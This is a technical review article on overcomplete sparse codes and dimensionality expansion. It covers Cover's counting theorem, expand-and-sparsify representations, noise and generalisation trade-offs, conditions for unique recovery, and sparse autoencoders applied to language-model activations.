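# Dimensionality expansion and sparse coding: useful representations and interpretable features

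## Overcomplete and sparse codes: the basic ideas

An overcomplete sparse code describes an input, such as a photograph, a sound or a sentence, with a few active units from a set larger than the input's number of dimensions. Neuroscientists have used the idea to explain why sensory areas of the brain have far more neurons than there are fibers in the nerves that feed them. Signal engineers use it to separate recordings into tones and clicks, and neural network researchers now use it to look for meaningful parts inside language models. Advocates claim that a very simple classifier can separate more classes from such a code than from the original input, and that a person can more easily say what each unit stands for.

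The vocabulary comes mostly from signal processing. An input x is a list of n numbers, such as the brightness of n pixels. A dictionary is a set of vectors of length n, called atoms. A weighted sum of atoms reconstructs the input, and the weights, or coefficients, make up the input's code, a. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix D, an exact code satisfies x = Da. A code is sparse if only a few of its coefficients are non-zero.

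Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, call a dictionary for signals of n samples complete if it has exactly n atoms and overcomplete if it has more. Engineers often make an overcomplete dictionary by merging two complete ones. Sinusoids suit steady tones and wavelets suit brief bumps, so a dictionary containing both can describe either with few atoms. Some of the dictionaries that Chen and colleagues used contain about n log₂ n atoms, or about thirteen per sample for a signal of 8,192 samples. Expansion is a broader term for any mapping of an input into a higher-dimensional space, whether or not the result is sparse.

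### Local, dense and sparse codes

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) places sparse codes between local codes and dense distributed codes. With a hundred units that are each either on or off, a local code can distinguish a hundred items, because each item has its own unit, as each character has its own key on a keyboard. A dense distributed code turns on about half the units for a typical item and uses every possible combination, so it can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ items, or roughly 10³⁰. A sparse code that turns on exactly five of the hundred units for each item can distinguish about 75 million items.

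Besides capacity, codes differ in how easy they are to read. The simplest way to read a code is with a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the units and compares it with a threshold. Classes are linearly separable if a single linear readout can tell them apart without error. A local code is trivial to read, but nothing learned about one item carries over to any other. With a dense code, the readout must use the whole population, two items present at once blend into a pattern that may be ambiguous, and the mapping from pattern to answer is usually not linearly separable. Sparse codes give up most of a dense code's capacity, which is more than any brain could use in a lifetime, and in return their patterns overlap much less.

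Neuroscientists also call a single neuron "sparse" if it responds to few inputs over its lifetime. The definition above instead concerns how many units are active for one input. Neurons can be sparse in the lifetime sense without meeting that definition. If a thousand neurons fire rarely but always together, each responds to few inputs, but any input that activates one of them activates them all.

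### Three atoms in the plane

A small example shows most of what matters. Take three atoms of length one in the plane, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, √3/2)

The input x = (0.5, 0.866) lies along the second atom. It needs two coefficients, 0.5 and 0.866, in the ordinary basis of horizontal and vertical axes, but only one in the three-atom dictionary, where its code is (0, 1, 0).

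Other codes also rebuild x exactly. The plane has two dimensions and the dictionary has three atoms, so at least one atom must be a linear combination of the others. Here d₂ = d₁ + d₃, so replacing any amount t of d₂ with t of d₁ and t of d₃ leaves x unchanged. Every code of the form (t, 1 − t, t) therefore rebuilds x exactly, and choosing among these infinitely many codes requires a further rule.

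| Code | Non-zero coefficients (L0) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The traditional rule in linear algebra is to take the code with the smallest sum of squares. Here that gives (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), which uses all three atoms although one would do. Chen and colleagues show the same problem with a large dictionary, where the least-squares rule spread a signal built from a single atom over many atoms. Minimising either the L0 count or the L1 norm in our example gives (0, 1, 0).

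Choosing codes by sparsity makes the mapping from input to code non-linear, even though rebuilding the input from the code is linear. For example, the code of d₁ is (1, 0, 0) and the code of d₃ is (0, 0, 1), but the code of their sum is (0, 1, 0) rather than (1, 0, 1). Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, make this point about the visual cortex, where using only the atoms needed for a given image would account for some mild non-linearities in the responses of neurons.

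Recovery means finding the features or atoms that actually generated the data, up to their order and scale. A code can reproduce the input exactly, be as sparse as possible, and still fail to recover them. In the same example, if the first and third atoms together had generated the input, the sparsest code would use the second atom instead.

### The sparse-coding objective

Real inputs contain noise, and an exact fit would spend atoms on it. The standard objective therefore accepts some error in exchange for sparsity:

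minimise over a:  ‖x − Da‖² + λ S(a)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(a) is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller penalty. The L0 count, the number of non-zero coefficients, measures "few active units" literally, but minimising it means searching through subsets of atoms, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dictionary. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With a fixed dictionary, it makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

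The L1 substitute shrinks coefficients because it penalizes their size as well as their number. For the input along d₂, the best coefficient on the second atom is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, this coefficient is 0.9, so the reconstruction is a tenth too short even though it uses the right atom.

When the dictionary isn't given, an algorithm can learn it from many inputs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes alternating between finding the codes with the atoms fixed and improving the atoms with the codes fixed. The atoms must keep a fixed length, because otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty by making every atom longer and every coefficient smaller, without making the codes any sparser.

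### Compression, and how the field turned away from it

Principal component analysis (PCA), the best-known alternative, produces a code that is shorter than the input and typically has most of its entries non-zero. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on, and keeps the first few. Of all linear summaries of the data with that many numbers, this one has the smallest squared error.

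The three atoms show what PCA can miss. Suppose that every data point lies on one of the three lines through the atoms, with equally many points on each line and the same spread to either side of the origin. The variance is then the same in every direction of the plane, so PCA cannot single out any pair of perpendicular axes, and no such pair could match three lines anyway. Lewicki and Sejnowski tested a similar case in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, mixing three sparse sources into two channels and fitting an overcomplete dictionary under an L1 rule. The learned atoms pointed in the true directions, though their lengths were less accurate, and the method also worked with four sources.

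In neuroscience, the idea began as a theory of economy. Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, proposed in 1961 that sensory pathways recode their messages to exploit redundancy, the statistical regularity that makes part of a message predictable from the rest. In one form of the proposal, the recoding reduces the number of impulses. In 1972 he suggested that a relatively small number of active "cardinal cells" represent what an animal perceives at a given moment. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow said he had been wrong about economy in the number of neurons, since the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres and the primary visual cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. He still believed in economy in the number of active neurons, because an animal learns by estimating how often things occur, and neurons that respond to many different things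 would distort those estimates.

Barlow found the evidence for extreme sparseness in the cortex weaker than the evidence for expansion. Estimates of firing rates had risen once physiologists recorded from animals without anaesthetic, and he was not convinced that the cortex had a large reserve of nearly silent cells.

In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) contrasted the "compact" codes produced by PCA-like schemes with "sparse distributed" codes. A sparse distributed code does not reduce the number of dimensions, and every cell is equally likely to respond over the whole range of images but unlikely to respond to any particular one. On 55 natural scenes, Field measured the kurtosis of model filters' responses, which is high when the distribution has a sharp peak and a heavy tail of strong responses. Kurtosis was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells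 in the mammalian visual cortex. Field had chosen the family of filters himself, but Olshausen and Field then learned the filters from photographs.

### Two claims, and why neither implies the other

Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, list several possible advantages of sparse codes, including that they make the structure of natural signals explicit and are easier for later stages to read out. These two advantages sound alike, and they are close to the two claims that have recurred in the field since.

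The separability claim is about a readout. According to Foldiak and Endres, a single-layer network is more likely to be able to learn a given output if its input is sparse, because a linear readout can then implement a larger share of all possible mappings. The legibility claim is about a person looking at one unit at a time. A monosemantic unit responds to one thing, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers test legibility by asking people to spot the odd one out among the inputs that activate a unit, or with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's written description of the unit predicts when the unit is active.

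A code can be separable without being legible. Multiplying a legible code a by any invertible matrix M that mixes its entries keeps every linearly separable class separable, because a readout with suitably changed weights gives the same answers from Ma as the old one gave from a. But each new unit combines many old ones. Foldiak and Endres use this argument to show that a code can lose its sparseness while a linear readout still works, and it can lose its legibility in the same way.

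A code can be sparse without being interpretable. If each of a million items is assigned five units at random out of ten thousand, the code is very sparse and its patterns overlap little, but the few hundred items that share a unit have nothing in common, so a person cannot interpret the units. Foldiak and Endres reserve the term "explicit" for codes in which separate parts stand for separate aspects of the item, and they regard sparseness as a heuristic for finding such codes, not the goal itself.

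Conversely, interpretable features can be inadequate for a linear readout. For example, one unit might be on when a picture contains a cat and another when it contains a dog. Both are easy to interpret, but no linear readout of these two units can pick out the pictures with exactly one of the animals. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold could not be negative, because a picture with neither animal gives a sum of zero, which must not exceed it. The two weights together would then also exceed the threshold, so the readout would wrongly accept pictures with both animals.

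Something similar happens with real data. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues made vectors from word statistics using either a sparse method or singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Both sets of vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. In a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 46 per cent for the decomposition and 92 per cent for the sparse vectors. The prediction tests alone would not have revealed this difference, although prediction of this kind is not quite the same as separating classes.

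### Raw inputs and the activations of a trained network

Older work expands raw inputs such as pixels, sound samples or the signals of smell receptors, while newer work expands the activations of a trained network, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. A network trained to classify already applies many non-linear steps so that a linear readout at the end can separate the classes. Expanding its activations may therefore add little separability, and the usual reason for doing so is to make them easier for people to interpret.

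Activations also differ from pixels in their geometry. The pixels of a photograph of an elephant and a pink ball are not the sum of the pixels of a photograph of each. Klindt and colleagues found that in a vision network, the sum of the activations for the two objects came close to the activations for the combined picture. Over ten examples, the match was well above their baseline for activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but no better than baseline for pixels (p ≈ 0.88). The sample is small, but the result fits the common working assumption that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents (such as "this text is in French"), corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

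In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The three atoms illustrate this if we treat the two axes as neurons and the atoms as features. The horizontal neuron then responds to all three features and the vertical neuron to two, so both are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues gave "superposition" its current sense in 2022, using toy networks.

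A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reconstruct its input while keeping few hidden units active. Here the input is a vector of activations from the network under study. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and its outgoing weights are called an atom. A latent may or may not match a feature of the network under study. The SAE's encoder is amortised, meaning that a fixed function computes each input's code in one pass, without a separate optimisation for each input.

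In the simplest design, which later variants modify, the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and sets negative results to zero. For the three atoms, an encoder whose weights are the atoms doubled and whose constant is −1 gives the correct code for each atom presented alone. But if the second atom is presented at half strength, the code is all zeros. At double strength, the code is (1, 3, 1), which rebuilds an input twice as long as the true one. The sparsest exact code is (0, 2, 0).

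## Theory: when expansion makes classes linearly separable

The readout for the cat and dog units failed because two weights and a threshold cannot sort four pictures in every possible way. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of ways a linear readout can sort a set of inputs. This formula is still the usual mathematical argument for expansion, because the number of ways grows quickly as dimensions are added.

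### Counting the labellings

Take P points in a space of N dimensions and give each point one of two labels. There are 2^P ways to do this. With the readout's threshold fixed at zero, the sign of the weighted sum decides the label. According to Cover's theorem, the number of labellings that some choice of weights can achieve is

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (i from 0 to N−1) of (P−1 choose i)

The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no set of N or fewer of them is linearly dependent. Random points almost always satisfy this, and as long as the condition holds, the positions of the points don't affect the count. An adjustable threshold counts as one extra dimension, because it acts like a weight on a coordinate that always equals 1. The geometry is much older than its use in pattern recognition. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving the theorem in two and three dimensions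 in 1826, and Schläfli with extending it to any number of dimensions.

The proof adds points one at a time. A line in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, provided they don't lie on one line. When a fourth point is added, each of these eight labellings extends to it in at least one way. A labellling extends in both ways if a line that produces it can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of the line then puts the point on either side. Requiring the line to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(3, 2) = 6 of the eight labellings extend in both ways. The total is 8 + 6 = 14. In general, the same step gives C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), and the formula follows from it.

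For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a readout with a threshold can therefore produce 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are XOR, or "exclusive or", which puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the other, and XOR with the labels swapped. Finding the pictures with exactly one animal is an XOR task. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate raises N from 3 to 4 and makes all 16 labellings possible. For XOR, the weights 1, 1 and −2 give sums of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which a threshold of ½ separates.

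With 20 points there are 1,048,576 labellings, and the share within reach depends heavily on N:

| Dimensions N | Achievable labellings | Share of all labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,072 | about 1% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

The share of labellings that are linearly separable equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than N heads, so it is exactly half when P = 2N. The transition also becomes sharper as P and N grow. NYU's notes on *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate the coin tosses with a bell curve. For 2,000 points, this approximation implies that about four labellings in a million are separable at 900 dimensions, and all but about four in a million at 1,100.

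Cover's count treats every labelling as equally likely. *curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, says this never holds in practice and calls such theories "almost of no use to pattern recognition". That seems too harsh about capacity, but it is fair about learning. A readout that can achieve every labelling of its training examples can also fit random labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label a new example correctly.

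### Why the expansion must be non-linear

Suppose a matrix M maps each input x to a longer vector Mx. A readout with weights w then computes w·(Mx), which equals (Mᵀw)·x, a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so any labelling it achieves could be achieved without the expansion. Cover's formula doesn't apply with the larger N, because the expanded points all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the input had.

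A threshold on each new unit is enough to change this. In the XOR example, a unit that turns on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 is active only for (1, 1), so its output equals the product x₁x₂ on the four points. In the simulations in *Cerebellum as a kernel machine* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2022), a random projection also gave better classification with a non-linear step than without one.

Even with thresholds, the new dimensions are not all equally useful. In an MIT lecture, the theoretical neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky gave the example of 100-dimensional inputs to a layer of 1,000 units with random weights. The data remain 100-dimensional unless the units have thresholds, which spread the data into all 1,000 dimensions. The spread is uneven, with more variance in the first 100 principal directions than truly random points would have. Cover's theorem does not depend on how much the data vary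 along each dimension, so it does not measure how much noise a readout will tolerate.

### What sparsity contributes

Cover's theorem does not require the expanded code to be sparse. The argument for sparsity is that it reduces interference between the codes of different items. If two codes each turn on k of m units at random, each active unit in the first has a k/m chance of being active in the second, so the two share k²/m units on average. With 100 of 2,000 units active, they share an average of 5, or a twentieth of each code. With 1,000 active, they share 500, or half.

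The difference matters most to a readout with a crude learning rule, such as one that stores each item by adding the item's label, +1 or −1, to the weights of the active units. After the readout has stored 100 items in the sparse code, presenting one of them again produces a signal of 100 from its own stored label and interference of typical size 54 from the other 99 items. In the code with half its units active, the signal is 1,000 but the interference is about 5,000.

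Most of this interference, however, comes from the units' average activity. If the learning rule and the readout both subtract that average, the interference falls to about 22 per cent of the signal in both codes. Sparsity therefore helps a simple readout considerably, but subtracting the average can give the same benefit with a dense random code of the same width.

Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, also found that sparser activity was not the whole explanation. In their model of the cerebellum, learning improved if each unit in the expanded layer received few connections, but not if it received many, even though the expansion made activity sparser to a similar degree in both cases.

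### Random projection followed by competition

The overlap calculation assumes that each item receives its own random code. A circuit, however, has to compute the code from the input, and similar inputs tend to receive similar codes. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020) analyses a simple way to compute a code, modelled on the fruit fly's olfactory system. The method multiplies an input x of d numbers by a random matrix Θ with m rows, where m is much larger than d, then sets the k largest of the m results to 1 and the rest to 0. Scaling x up or down doesn't change its code, so the analysis takes all inputs to have length one.

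A unit is in the top k, and so active, if its row of Θ is one of the k rows closest to x. Each unit therefore responds only to inputs in a region around its row, and for a fixed k these regions shrink as m grows. To approximate a function f, Dasgupta and Tosh set each unit's weight to the average of f over its region. The readout's prediction for x is the mean weight of the active units. If f changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the prediction is wrong by at most λ times the width of the widest region.

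Sufficiently narrow regions also make classes linearly separable. Suppose two classes are always at least a distance g apart. Once each unit's region is narrower than g, no unit responds to members of both classes. A linear readout can then separate the classes without error, however complicated the boundary between them, by giving a weight of +1 to units that respond to the first class and −1 to units that respond to the second.

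Their main theorem bounds the error over all inputs. With high probability over the choice of Θ, and provided that k is at least of the order of d log m, the error is no more than

c_d λ (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

where c_d depends only on d. A wide enough code thus makes any such function available to a linear readout, though "wide enough" can be very wide. Halving the bound at a fixed k takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, which is four times as many for d = 3 and more than 500 trillion times as many for d = 50. With the fly's figures of roughly 50 inputs, 2,000 units and 100 active, the last factor is about 0.97, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a circuit of that size.

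Real data may be easier, since they often lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. However, Dasgupta and Tosh prove that the top-k rule does not achieve a bound that depends on the manifold's dimension d₀ instead of d. In their counterexample, the inputs lie on a circle in d-dimensional space and k = 1. Most rows of Θ point far away from the circle, so their units never become active. Only about m^(1/(d−1)) units are ever active, up to constants and logarithms. For d = 4, that is roughly a hundred units out of a million.

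Giving each unit its own threshold fixes this. If the threshold is set so that the unit fires for a fraction k/m of the inputs, every unit is used, and the error falls as (k/m)^(1/d₀). On the circle, doubling the number of units now halves the bound. However, some inputs might activate no unit, so k has to exceed a minimum that still depends on d. Drawing the rows of Θ from the manifold itself removes d from the bound, even under the original top-k rule.

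Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, tested how much this matters at practical sizes. On 73 tabular classification tasks, they compared random rows, rows drawn from the training inputs, and rows learned by gradient descent. Learned rows beat random ones by a median of 3.0 percentage points with m = d, but by only 0.13 with m = 256d, which was not statistically significant. Random expansion therefore came close to learned expansion at widths far below the exponential ones in the theory. Rows drawn from the data stayed 0.65 to 1.68 points behind learned ones at every width, even though theory favours them over random rows. Asghari and colleagues attribute this to repeated rows, because the construction runs out of distinct training examples at large m.

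Their results also separate the effect of sparsity from that of width. On these tasks, a learned code with at most a tenth of its units active was about as accurate as a dense layer of the same width at every size they tried. With only one unit in a hundred active, the sparse code was 2.4 points less accurate than the dense layer at m = 4d but only 0.35 points less accurate at m = 256d, so wider codes can be sparser without losing as much accuracy.

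### Learning from a limited sample

Dasgupta and Tosh's theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but they construct those weights from averages of f over whole regions, and a learner has only a sample. Sinha and Tosh (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, deal with finite samples for density estimation, the problem of estimating how common each kind of input is.

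Their estimator counts how often each unit fires over n sample inputs. Each unit's region covers about k/m of the sphere on which the inputs lie, so the firing frequency divided by that area estimates the density near the unit's row. The estimate for a new input is the average over its k active units, which again is a linear readout of the code. With m proportional to n and a suitable k, the largest error anywhere on the sphere shrinks at the rate

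(log n / n)^(β/(2β + d − 1))

where β measures the smoothness of the density. Sinha and Tosh also prove a matching lower bound for d > 4, so no other method can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster. A variant finds the density's peaks, and its error shrinks at about n^(−1/(d+3)), which is also optimal up to logarithms.

The optimal rate is slow when d is large. For β = 1 and d = 50, halving the error takes more than two quadrillion times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. No estimator can avoid this in the worst case, so the slowness is due to the difficulty of the problem rather than to sparse codes. Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods also achieve optimal rates. A random sparse code matches them with a readout that only has to count and average.

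### Random expansion amplifies noise

Separating inputs is useful only if they represent different stimuli. The smell of an orange differs a little from one sniff to the next, and a code that pulls those variants apart makes them harder for a readout to classify as the same smell. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) studied this problem in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, modeling each stimulus as a cluster of inputs whose spread represents noise. They found that random expansion amplifies the noise, and does so more as the code becomes sparser.

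Sompolinsky measures noise on a scale from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for patterns as different as two unrelated ones. In his example, input noise of 0.2 became 0.6 after one random expansion. The effect is easy to calculate for a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights. If the inputs are strings of +1 and −1, noise of 0.2 means that a tenth of the entries have flipped, and the two versions have a correlation of 0.8. A unit fires if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which sets the fraction of active units:

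| Fraction of units active | Active units shared by unrelated inputs | Active units shared by two versions of one input | Noise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.41 |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 49% | 0.53 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 38% | 0.63 |

Making the code sparser reduces the overlap between unrelated inputs, as intended, but it also reduces the overlap between versions of the same input. Mao and Ryali, in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, explain that this noise grows because, when few units are active, the ones that switch on or off make up a larger share of the pattern.

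The second problem Babadi and Sompolinsky found is that some pairs of clusters end up closer together than they would by chance, because all the expanded patterns come from a low-dimensional input. Sparsity reduces these excess overlaps but increases the noise, so with random weights the readout works best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

Widening the layer doesn't solve the problem. In Sompolinsky's calculations, the readout's error kept falling with width only if the inputs were free of noise. With noisy inputs, it levelled off above zero for several types of linear readout. This is compatible with Dasgupta and Tosh's result that error goes to zero as m grows, because their bound improves only if the active fraction, k/m, shrinks. If that fraction stays the same, adding units does not make the regions smaller.

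### Weights that encode the clusters

Babadi and Sompolinsky's remedy is to replace the random weights with weights that reflect the clusters. They assign a random sparse target pattern to the centre of each cluster. The weight from input unit i to expanded unit j is then a sum over clusters, as Krüppel and Tetzlaff (2020), in *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity*, write it out:

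w_ji ∝ Σ over clusters of (S_i − ½)(R_j − f)

Here S_i is the centre's value at input i, R_j is the target value of unit j, and f is the fraction of active units. The product is positive when input and target are both on or both off, so an input near a centre pushes the expanded layer towards that centre's target. Different versions of the same stimulus then produce nearly the same code. Because this limits the noise, the code can be very sparse, which also removes most of the excess overlap between clusters.

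Mao and Ryali point out that this remedy uses the centre of every cluster, which in some ways is more detailed information than the class labels. Babadi and Sompolinsky present it as a form of unsupervised learning because the weights don't use those labels. Mao and Ryali add that the benefit fades as the number of clusters grows, until the overlaps are as bad as with random weights. The result is better read as showing what suitable weights could achieve than how a circuit would find them.

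Random weights have an advantage when such knowledge is missing. Bae and colleagues compared a random projection with six ways of tuning units to particular inputs, such as the most frequent ones or those near a class boundary. The tuned units usually did better. But with only five units, and with half the input dimensions irrelevant to the task, random projection came a close second.

### Discrimination and generalisation

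In Babadi and Sompolinsky's model, the clusters have unrelated labels, so the class of one cluster doesn't help a learner predict the class of its neighbour. In many tasks, though, similar inputs need similar outputs, and a learner should use that similarity. For example, an arm that is slightly further forward needs a slightly different command. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of task in one model, with random weights and a shared threshold that sets the fraction of active units.

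In the first task, the readout had to sort noisy versions of random patterns into two arbitrary categories. Performance was best with fewer than a tenth of the units active, regardless of the number of patterns, the amount of noise or the dimension of the input. In the second task, the readout had to learn a continuous function from a limited number of examples. The best code was much denser for functions that vary slowly, especially when training examples were scarce.

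Xie and colleagues explain this through the network's kernel, which gives the overlap between two codes as a function of the similarity between their inputs. For the sorting task, only two values of the kernel matter, because overlap should be low between clusters and stay high within them. A sparse code reduces the overlap between clusters enough to make up for the overlap it loses within them. For a continuous function, the kernel's values at all similarities matter. What the readout learns from one example carries over to a new input only through the units that both activate. In a very sparse code, a new input shares few active units with any example, so little carries over. A denser code spreads each example's influence more widely, which suits a slowly varying function but blurs one that varies quickly.

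No level of sparsity is therefore best for every linear readout. Losing the overlap between the representations of two inputs lets a readout give them different answers, but it also prevents the readout from applying what it learned about one to the other. This is a trade-off between discrimination and generalisation, and Cover's theorem addresses only discrimination.

### Separable codes whose units have no meaning

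These results all concern what a readout can do with the whole code, and none requires any single unit to represent anything. In a random expansion, each unit responds to the inputs closest to a randomly chosen direction. Redrawing Θ would replace every unit with a different one, but the same guarantees would hold.

Fitting the weights to the data doesn't necessarily change this. Babadi and Sompolinsky's remedy gives each cluster a random target pattern, so although the code is designed to make classification easy, its units are as polysemantic as when units are randomly assigned to the million items. If the rows of the weight matrix are drawn from the data instead, each unit responds to inputs that resemble one particular example, which is closer to something a person could describe. But Dasgupta and Tosh's proof only requires those inputs to be near one another, and nearby inputs may not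 share a property that anyone could name.

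## Theory: when a sparse code can be recovered uniquely

In a random expansion, redrawing the weights replaces every unit, so no unit can be used to identify what generated the data. Recovery requires that only one sparse code fits the data and that an algorithm can find it. Mathematicians have worked out conditions for each requirement, whether the dictionary is already known or has to be learned along with the codes.

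### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It starts with every coefficient at zero and a residual equal to the input. At each step it computes the inner product of the residual with every atom and selects the atom whose inner product has the largest absolute value. It adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the same multiple of the atom from the residual. A later subtraction can undo part of an earlier one, so the method may return to the same atom many times. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting the coefficients of all selected atoms by least squares after every step.

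L1 minimisation chooses all the coefficients at once. Basis pursuit, the version Chen and colleagues proposed, finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce the signal exactly. Writing each coefficient as the difference of two non-negative numbers turns this into a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

Both methods can fail when atoms resemble one another. Mutual coherence, μ, measures the resemblance as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length one. Suppose that k atoms make up the input and that c is the largest of their coefficients in absolute value. The atom with coefficient c has an inner product with the input of at least c(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most cμ. An inactive atom's inner product is at most ckμ. Matching pursuit therefore begins with a correct atom if 1 −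 (k − 1)μ exceeds kμ, or equivalently if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The new residual is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step, and the orthogonal version finishes after k steps. Under the same condition, L1 minimisation also finds the code, and no other code has k or fewer non-zero coefficients.

For example, a dictionary for 64-dimensional inputs can combine two bases of 64 atoms each. Each identity atom has a single nonzero entry, and every entry of a Hadamard atom is +1/8 or −1/8. Atoms from the same basis are orthogonal, and atoms from different bases have an inner product of ±1/8, so μ = 1/8 and the bound is 4.5 active atoms. If four atoms are active and the largest coefficient has magnitude c, the strongest atom's inner product with the input has magnitude at least 5c/8, compared with at most 4c/8 for any inactive atom. With five active atoms,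 the first limit falls to 4c/8 and the second rises to 5c/8, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The bound is lower than the true limit here. If p spikes and q Hadamard atoms can produce the same signal, then pq is at least 64, so p + q is at least 16. Two different codes for the same signal with seven or fewer atoms each would involve at most 14 atoms, fewer than the required 16, so the sparsest code is unique up to k = 7. Uniqueness fails at k = 8 because the sum of eight suitably placed spikes equals the sum of eight Hadamard atoms. For the three atoms in the plane, μ = 1/2 and the bound is 1.5, so it guarantees uniqueness only for one active atom. No guarantee could cover two, because the second atom equals the sum of the other two.

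Coherence gives only weak guarantees for large dictionaries. With N atoms in M dimensions, the coherence μ is at least √((N − M)/(M(N − 1))), or about 1/√M when N is much larger than M. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,896 atoms on 768-dimensional activations from the language model GPT-2 Small. Even for an ideal dictionary of that size, coherence guarantees unique recovery only up to 14 active atoms, and their autoencoder used about 36 per token.

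### Compressed sensing and random dictionaries

Compressed sensing gives better bounds by considering all small sets of atoms instead of the worst pair. Its usual condition is the restricted isometry property of order 2K. A dictionary D has this property if multiplying by D changes the squared length of any vector with at most 2K non-zero entries by no more than a fraction δ. If two codes with K active atoms produced the same input, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and D would map it to zero, which is impossible if δ is below 1. For smaller δ, L1 minimisation also finds the code. A random Gaussian matrix has the property with high probability if

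M ≥ C K log(N/K)

for some constant C. Roughly speaking, the logarithm appears because the M measurements have to distinguish all the possible sets of K active atoms, and the logarithm of the number of sets grows like K log(N/K).

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million features, with 100 active at once. Non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while recovering the features with a linear map, even approximately, needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096. Both estimates omit constants and are only rough, but the example shows that a network can represent features linearly even if no linear map can recover them all. For O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary, with K = 36 active atoms, K log(N/K) is about 221, well below the model's 768 dimensions.

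The theorem assumes that the atoms point in random directions, but we have no reason to expect this after training. A network might represent the days of the week in similar directions, for example. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.9, the squared length of their difference is 0.2, but the property requires it to be close to 2. So δ is at least 0.9 even for sets of two atoms.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 published weight matrices from a language model with random matrices of the same shape. It measured cross-talk, which is how much the best linear readout of one feature responds to all the others, relative to the lowest average possible for that shape. Random matrices came within 0.05 per cent of this minimum, while the published ones exceeded it by 0.55 to 20 per cent. SAEs trained on a randomly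 initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.65 per cent of the minimum in all ten layers tested, so for that model the larger excesses came from what the model had learned, not from SAE training.

This is evidence against treating trained dictionaries as random, but it does not show that recovery fails, because cross-talk is a different measure from the restricted isometry property. As Borobia and colleagues point out, a dictionary made of several copies of one basis reaches the minimum cross-talk exactly, even though its duplicate atoms are indistinguishable. SAE atoms may also differ from the directions that the network uses.

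### Learning the dictionary as well

K-SVD, an algorithm by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, alternates between improving the codes and improving the atoms. It usually finds the codes by orthogonal matching pursuit with a limit of k atoms, then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes only the inputs that use it and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. A singular value decomposition of the remainder gives the best-fitting single direction and a coefficient for each input, which replace the old atom and its coefficients. Inputs that did not use the atom keep a coefficient of zero, so the update cannot make the codes less sparse. An atom update never increases the reconstruction error, but the whole problem is non-convex, so the algorithm can end with a poor dictionary.

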